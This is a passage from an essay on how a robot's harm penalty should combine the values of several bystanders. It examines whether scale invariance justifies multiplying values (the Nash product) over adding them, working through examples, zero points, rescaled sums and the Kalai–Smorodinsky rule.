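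These results are only a rough guide to how many goals a person can reach, because empowerment includes influence that serves no goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can either help a person reach any of four goals or give them seven switches that affect none of the goals. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment, while the help gives about 3.7. In their comparison of 1,000 random environments with one person and 50 states each, the average rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on individual power was 0.58, even though these environments contained no useless switches.

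## Whether scale invariance is a good reason to multiply

Unlike goal counts, ordinary value functions have no common unit. The main argument for multiplying people's values is that the product can rank outcomes without one. But multiplying causes problems when a value is zero or negative, so the argument has to be strong enough to outweigh those problems.

### The case for the product

An AI that infers Ben's values from his behavior gets numbers in an arbitrary unit. If it adds them to Ana's, the total depends on that unit. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) considers a rule that picks one numerical scale per person and adds the results, and compares it to ranking objects by adding their mass in grams to their height in inches.

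*Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) sets out the rules that physicists follow when they combine quantities. We can add or compare two quantities only if they are of the same kind, but we can multiply any two. For example, a mass times an acceleration is a force, but a mass plus an acceleration is meaningless. If Ana's value and Ben's value are different kinds of quantity, we can multiply them but not add them. This takes the rules further than Nebel's essay does, since the essay treats everyone's welfare as one kind of quantity.

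The product also gives people no reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel, as in Moulin's example of the shared radio. Aziz points out in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that under a rule that maximizes the sum of reported utilities, someone who reports the highest utility for every item gets every item.

A third advantage is that nobody has to say how many units of Ana's welfare equal one unit of Ben's. The economist Kenneth Arrow said he would like to be a utilitarian but had "nowhere those utilities come from". Nebel (2024), in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, reads this remark as a doubt about whether well-being can be added up at all.

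Even if we average over guesses about how the units compare, the sum still depends on whose units we use. Suppose one unit of Ben's is equally likely to be worth 0.1, 1 or 10 units of Ana's, which is 3.7 on average. Ben's gain of 2 from switching to route B is then worth 7.4 of Ana's units on average. Ana loses only 3, so the robot takes B. If we use Ben's units instead, one unit of Ana's is equally likely to be worth 10, 1 or 0.1, which is also 3.7 on average. Ana's loss of 3 is now worth 11.1 on average and Ben gains only 2, so the robot takes A. The sum leads to opposite choices from the same beliefs, while the product leads to B in both cases.

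### If the zeros are arbitrary too

This case assumes that only the units are arbitrary. Sen observed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again if the zeros are arbitrary too. Arrow had shown that any method of combining people's rankings into a social ranking violates at least one of a few modest conditions, such as having no dictator.

Nebel explains that when we compare two outcomes, each person has only two numbers. We can turn these into any other two numbers in the same order by changing that person's unit and zero. If such changes can't affect the ranking, the rule can't use the sizes of the numbers, only who prefers which outcome.

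In the two-person example, Ana has 10 on route A and 7 on route B, while Ben has 4 on A and 6 on B. Suppose the rule puts B above A. Changing the unit and zero of each person's scale can turn Ana's numbers into 1,000 and 0, and Ben's into 0 and 0.001. The rule must therefore put (0, 0.001) above (1,000, 0), where Ana's number comes first. The same reasoning applies whenever they disagree about two outcomes, so the rule always follows Ben's preference. If it instead puts A above B, it always follows Ana's.

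A can't tie with (7, 6) either. If it did, it would also tie with (7, 7), because we can turn Ben's 4 and 6 into 4 and 7. But (7, 7) is better for Ben than (7, 6) and no worse for Ana, so A can't tie with both.

The product therefore needs zeros that mark levels that matter ethically. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash Aggregation of Savage Preferences*, fixes a zero for every possible preference before multiplying. This makes the method consistent, but a zero fixed by a rule need not mark such a level. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem is to use richer information about well-being than separate rankings provide.

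Some of that information could come from each person's own preferences. We measure lengths by laying rods end to end, and Nebel considers measuring well-being in a similar way, for example by joining experiences in sequence. An experience has a value of zero if adding it to a sequence never makes the sequence better or worse, and a positive value if adding it always makes the sequence better. The unit is still arbitrary, as it is for length.

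If a social ranking can use only this information about each person, changing one person's unit can't affect it. Scale invariance then follows from the limit on information, so the designer doesn't have to assume it. When all values are positive, the product gives the only such ranking that treats people alike and places one outcome above another whenever it is better for everyone.

This is an attractive foundation for the product, but it doesn't suit harm, because its zero is a neutral experience and a robot that hurts someone can give them an experience worse than neutral. Nebel finds it hard to think of a conception of well-being on which values are always positive, as lengths are. Once values can be zero or negative, no such ranking can treat people alike and also satisfy strong Pareto. Nebel takes this as evidence that a rule for settling conflicts of interest needs comparisons between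 people. A designer can keep all values positive by moving the zero down to some terrible condition, but then a person's own preferences no longer determine where the zero is.

### Equal fractions of unequal stakes

Suppose the robot must either interrupt a game that Ana is enjoying or injure Ben. Interrupting the game costs Ana half of her enjoyment, and the injury costs Ben half of his health. If zero means no enjoyment for Ana and no health for Ben, both harms leave a kept share of 0.5, and the robot is indifferent between the two.

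Such differences don't affect which option has the higher product, even when the designer knows everyone's units. Suppose the numbers are hours of free time. Ana has 10 hours on route A and 7 on route B, while Ben has 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B. The product is 4 for A and 4.2 for B, so the robot chooses B, where Ana loses three hours and Ben gains 12 minutes. It makes the same choice if Ben has 400 hours on A and 600 on B, where Ana still loses three hours but Ben gains 200.

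Nebel cites the French strikes of May 1968, which ended with the same percentage raise for everyone. In the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's account, laborers who earned 80 pounds a month received 10 more, while executives who earned 800 received 100 more. Radicals felt cheated because they thought this greatly increased inequality. If each person's zero is set at no income, the Nash product would count the two raises as equal. It would also count a cut of 100 pounds for an executive as equal to a cut of 10 for a laborer.

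A defender of the product can reply that Ana's zero should be much lower, because losing a game is much less bad than losing one's health. Suppose the uninterrupted game leaves Ana at 10, and the designer moves her zero from 0 to −990, the level at which she would lose her health too. Interrupting the game now leaves her with a share of 0.995, while the injury still leaves Ben with 0.5, so the robot interrupts the game.

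This gives the right answer, but in choosing the zero the designer has compared Ana's stakes with Ben's, which the product was supposed to avoid. A small loss lowers the logarithm of a person's kept share by roughly the loss divided by the distance from baseline to zero. Raising Ana's distance from 10 to 1,000 therefore cuts the weight of her small losses to a hundredth. A designer who adds values could do the same by changing Ana's unit.

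Zeros might still be easier to agree on than units, although a designer can describe either in words that apply to everyone. A zero could be death or the loss of one's health, and each person's value function would then determine how far away it is. *Ethics without numbers* includes a rule called "Interval-Weighted Summation" that describes units in this way. It assigns each person a reference interval, such as the difference a broken arm would make to them, and adds up everyone's gains and losses as multiples of their own interval. The rule needs no zero, and it is as independent of how anyone writes the numbers as the Nash product is.

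Both methods rest on a judgment that the same described condition matters equally to different people. More people may accept that judgment about death than about a broken arm. But everyday choices provide more evidence about ordinary losses than about death, so an AI can probably estimate their size more accurately.

Errors also matter more under the product than under a sum. If the designer overestimates the distance from Ana's baseline to her zero by 1 percent, the logarithmic penalty is about 1 percent too low for a small loss, 1.4 percent too low if she loses half of the distance, and 3.7 percent too low if she loses nine-tenths. If the designer adds losses instead and overestimates her reference interval by 1 percent, the penalty is about 1 percent too low for a loss of any size.

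People can agree on a zero most easily when the situation has an obvious one. For people dividing an inheritance, it is receiving nothing, and for bargainers, it is failing to reach a deal. Harm has no equally obvious zero. Nebel doubts that there is a worst possible life to use as one, since any life, however bad, could contain more suffering.

### New units or a real change

In 1977 Sen questioned the argument that a rule must be scale-invariant because units are arbitrary. If everyone's welfare numbers double, either someone has halved the unit of measurement or everyone is really better off. Scale invariance requires the same ranking in both cases, even though only the first is just a change of units.

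*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) illustrates the problem with two people and two options. The first option gives them 40 and 70, and the second gives them 50 each. Society prefers the option with the higher total unless someone falls below a certain level, say 30, in which case it gives priority to the worst-off person. It therefore prefers the first option. If everyone's welfare halves, the options become (20, 35) and (25, 25), and society prefers the second because the worst-off person does better.

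If someone then halves the unit of measurement, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50). A rule that uses only the numbers must again rank the first option higher, although nobody's welfare has changed since society came to prefer the second. Morreau and Weymark solve this by making the scale part of the rule's input, so the rule can rank the same numbers differently on different scales.

Nebel objects that this seems to give up on finding a single formula that works in every unit. *Utils and Shmutils* proposes applying the formula to quantities with units attached, such as 5 kilograms, instead of bare numbers.

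Trees that double in height every year are an example of this. Suppose one gardener grows a one-meter tree for one year and another for two years, while a second gardener grows two such trees for 21 months each. The first gardener's trees average 3 meters and the second's about 3.4. Multiplying all the times by 12 reverses the ranking, so that the first gardener's trees are taller on average. This doesn't mean that time has a natural unit, because the growth formula contains a constant, the doubling time of one year, which anyone who measures time in months can write as 12 months.

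Sakamoto's example of yen and dollars works the same way. At 100 yen to the dollar, a rule that applies some function g to incomes in dollars gives the same ranking if it applies g to 0.01 times each income in yen. The conversion factor adjusts for the change of currency, so the rule doesn't have to be scale-invariant in the traditional sense.

These examples change everyone's scale together, but the distinction also applies when only one person's scale changes. Suppose a designer scores outcomes by adding Ana's value to twice Ben's. The 2 is an exchange rate between their units. If the designer changes Ben's units so that his numbers are ten times as large, the rate becomes 0.2 and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if Ben's stakes really become ten times as large and the rate stays at 2, but then Ben arguably should have more influence.

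The proof that singles out the product requires the ranking to stay the same in both cases. The fact that units are arbitrary justifies this requirement only for the change of notation.

Even taking the logarithm of the product requires a constant to divide by. Nebel explains that 5 grams has no logarithm, though the ratio of 5 grams to another mass does. In the kept share, the constant for each person is the distance from their zero point to their baseline.

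*Ethics without numbers* looks for a better defense of the stronger requirement. One possible argument is that nobody could detect a real change that multiplied all of a person's values by the same factor, so if the right ranking depended on such a change, we could never know which ranking was right. Nebel replies that the right ranking doesn't have to be fully knowable, and that two possibilities can differ even if we can't tell them apart. Nebel accepts that scale-invariant rules are simpler, because they need no special levels or constants, but regards this as only one consideration.

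The argument from ignorance is stronger for a robot, which can act only on what it can find out. If it has only bare numbers for Ana and Ben, it has no way to convert between their units. But it can create a unit by checking how much a familiar loss, such as an hour's delay, lowers Ben's own value function. It can't learn from his behavior whether an hour matters as much to him as it does to Ana, or whether reaching his zero point would be as bad for him as reaching hers would be for her.

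### Invariance in bargaining

Scale invariance is easier to defend in bargaining theory, where the product originated. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, interprets scale invariance as requiring the outcome to depend on players' utilities in proportion to what the players could achieve. This makes sense if a player's best possible result affects their bargaining power.

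Nakamura argues that scale invariance becomes questionable if the welfare function is given from outside. It then becomes easier to defend another of Nash's assumptions, that an outcome chosen from a large set should also be chosen from any smaller subset that contains it. Critics object to this assumption because removing options can shift bargaining power, but that doesn't matter if bargaining power doesn't determine the result. A side-effect penalty is given from outside in this sense, because a designer writes it and the bystanders don't negotiate. Nakamura shows that if the choice only has to stay the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same factor, weighted products can still represent the solutions, but without first dividing each person's utility by their maximum.

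Even in bargaining, scale invariance alone doesn't lead to the product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in the form that Nakamura uses, divides each person's utility by the highest they could get and maximizes the lowest of these fractions. Changing a person's units doesn't change their fraction, so this rule is scale-invariant too. Nakamura's main result describes a family of scale-invariant solutions, with this rule at one extreme and the product at the other.

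The Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can disagree. Suppose route B leaves Ana with 6 instead of 7, and the robot can choose only between A and B. The highest possible values are then 10 for Ana and 6 for Ben. As a fraction of these values, the lowest result is 4/6 on A and 6/10 on B, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects A. If inaction becomes available, Ben's highest possible value rises to 10. The lowest fractions are now 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, so the rule ranks B above A. The product ranks A above B in both cases, by 40 to 36.

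### Adding after rescaling

A designer can also make a sum scale-invariant by first rescaling everyone's values to a common range. Aziz reviews why researchers in voting and fair division often do this. Rescaling gives both the sum and the minimum the scale invariance they otherwise lack. The rescaled values show how much of their best possible result each person gets, and they give everyone an equal say, as if each had one vote to spread over the options. Rescaling also stops people from dominating the result by reporting enormous utilities. Supporters of the Nash product make several of the same claims for it.

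Dhillon and Mertens studied a well-known version in 1999 under the name "relative utilitarianism". Each person's worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1, and the rule adds the rescaled values. In the running example, the scores depend heavily on what else the robot can do. Here route E leaves both people at 0, and a new route F leaves Ana at −10 and Ben at 0:

| Options | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best route |
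|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 1 | 1 | not available | A and B tie |
| Inaction, A, B, C | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 | A |
| The same and E | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 | A |
| The same, E and F | 1.4 | 1.45 | 1 | B |

If the robot can choose only between A and B, the two routes tie no matter how much either person stands to lose. When inaction and route C are also available, C scores higher than B, even though C leaves Ben with nothing. Ana has 7 on route B, but B is her worst option, so her 7 counts as 0. Adding route F makes the robot switch from A to B, even though both people do worse on F than on A or B.

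The product scores 40 for A and 42 for B in every row, but only because its zero points are fixed. If the designer adds kept shares, with a fixed zero point and a fixed baseline for each person, A beats B by 1.4 to 1.3 in every row. The methods differ in how much they take from the set of options:

| Method | What it takes from the set of options |
|---|---|
| Product with fixed zero points | Nothing |
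| Product with zero at each person's worst option | Each person's worst value |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with fixed zero points | Each person's best value |
| Relative utilitarianism | Each person's worst and best values |
| Sum after making each person's values add up to 1 | Each person's values for all options |
| Sum of kept shares with fixed zero points and baselines | Nothing |

People can also manipulate rescaling to the range of the options by lying. With inaction and routes A, B, C and E available, Ben can report that his worst options leave him at 3 instead of 0 and that inaction leaves him at 7 instead of 10. His range shrinks from 10 to 4, so the difference between A and B counts for more, and B wins by 1.45 to 1.25. Misreporting a zero point has a similar effect under the product.

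Another drawback of normalized sums, which Aziz mentions, is that maximizing them can leave someone worse off when there is more to share. Maximizing the product avoids this for divisible goods with additive utilities, but that is weak evidence about harm, because the robot isn't distributing a stock of goods.

Aziz also describes a criterion that doesn't depend on anyone's scale. An outcome passes at level α if, after everyone's values for the other available outcomes are multiplied by α, none of those outcomes is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Any outcome that achieves a fraction α of the highest possible normalized sum passes at that level.

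This criterion would make a poor harm penalty because, although it is scale-invariant, it can rank ruining one person above harming two people moderately. With inaction available, route C passes at a level of 0.99, because Ana has 10 on route C and would have only 9.9 after the reduction. Route B already fails at 0.7, because the reduced values of (7, 7) are as good for Ana as route B and better for Ben.

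The ranking by kept shares is scale-invariant whether a designer adds the shares or multiplies them, so scale invariance is no reason to prefer one over the other. A designer who thinks concentrated harm is worse has a reason to multiply, but that reason is a view about how harm should be distributed.

### What a designer has to accept

To get from scale invariance to the product, a designer has to accept four premises:

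1. **People count equally, and helping one person without hurting anyone else is an improvement.** This is the least controversial premise, though a designer who wants to give people different weights can replace it and get a weighted product.
2. **Everyone has a meaningful zero point, and every outcome that the robot could cause is above it.** This is often reasonable when people divide goods, but a robot that can seriously injure people needs a very low zero point, which is hard to locate.
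3. **Losing a given fraction of the distance to zero is equally bad for everyone, however much they really have at stake.** The arbitrariness of units doesn't establish this. The designer can choose zero points that make it plausible, but only by comparing what different people stand to lose.
4. **The ranking can use nothing about people except their distances above zero.** If it can also use a baseline or a reference loss, the designer can make a sum scale-invariant too. A harm penalty needs a baseline anyway to determine what counts as harm, so its designer already has the information that this premise excludes.
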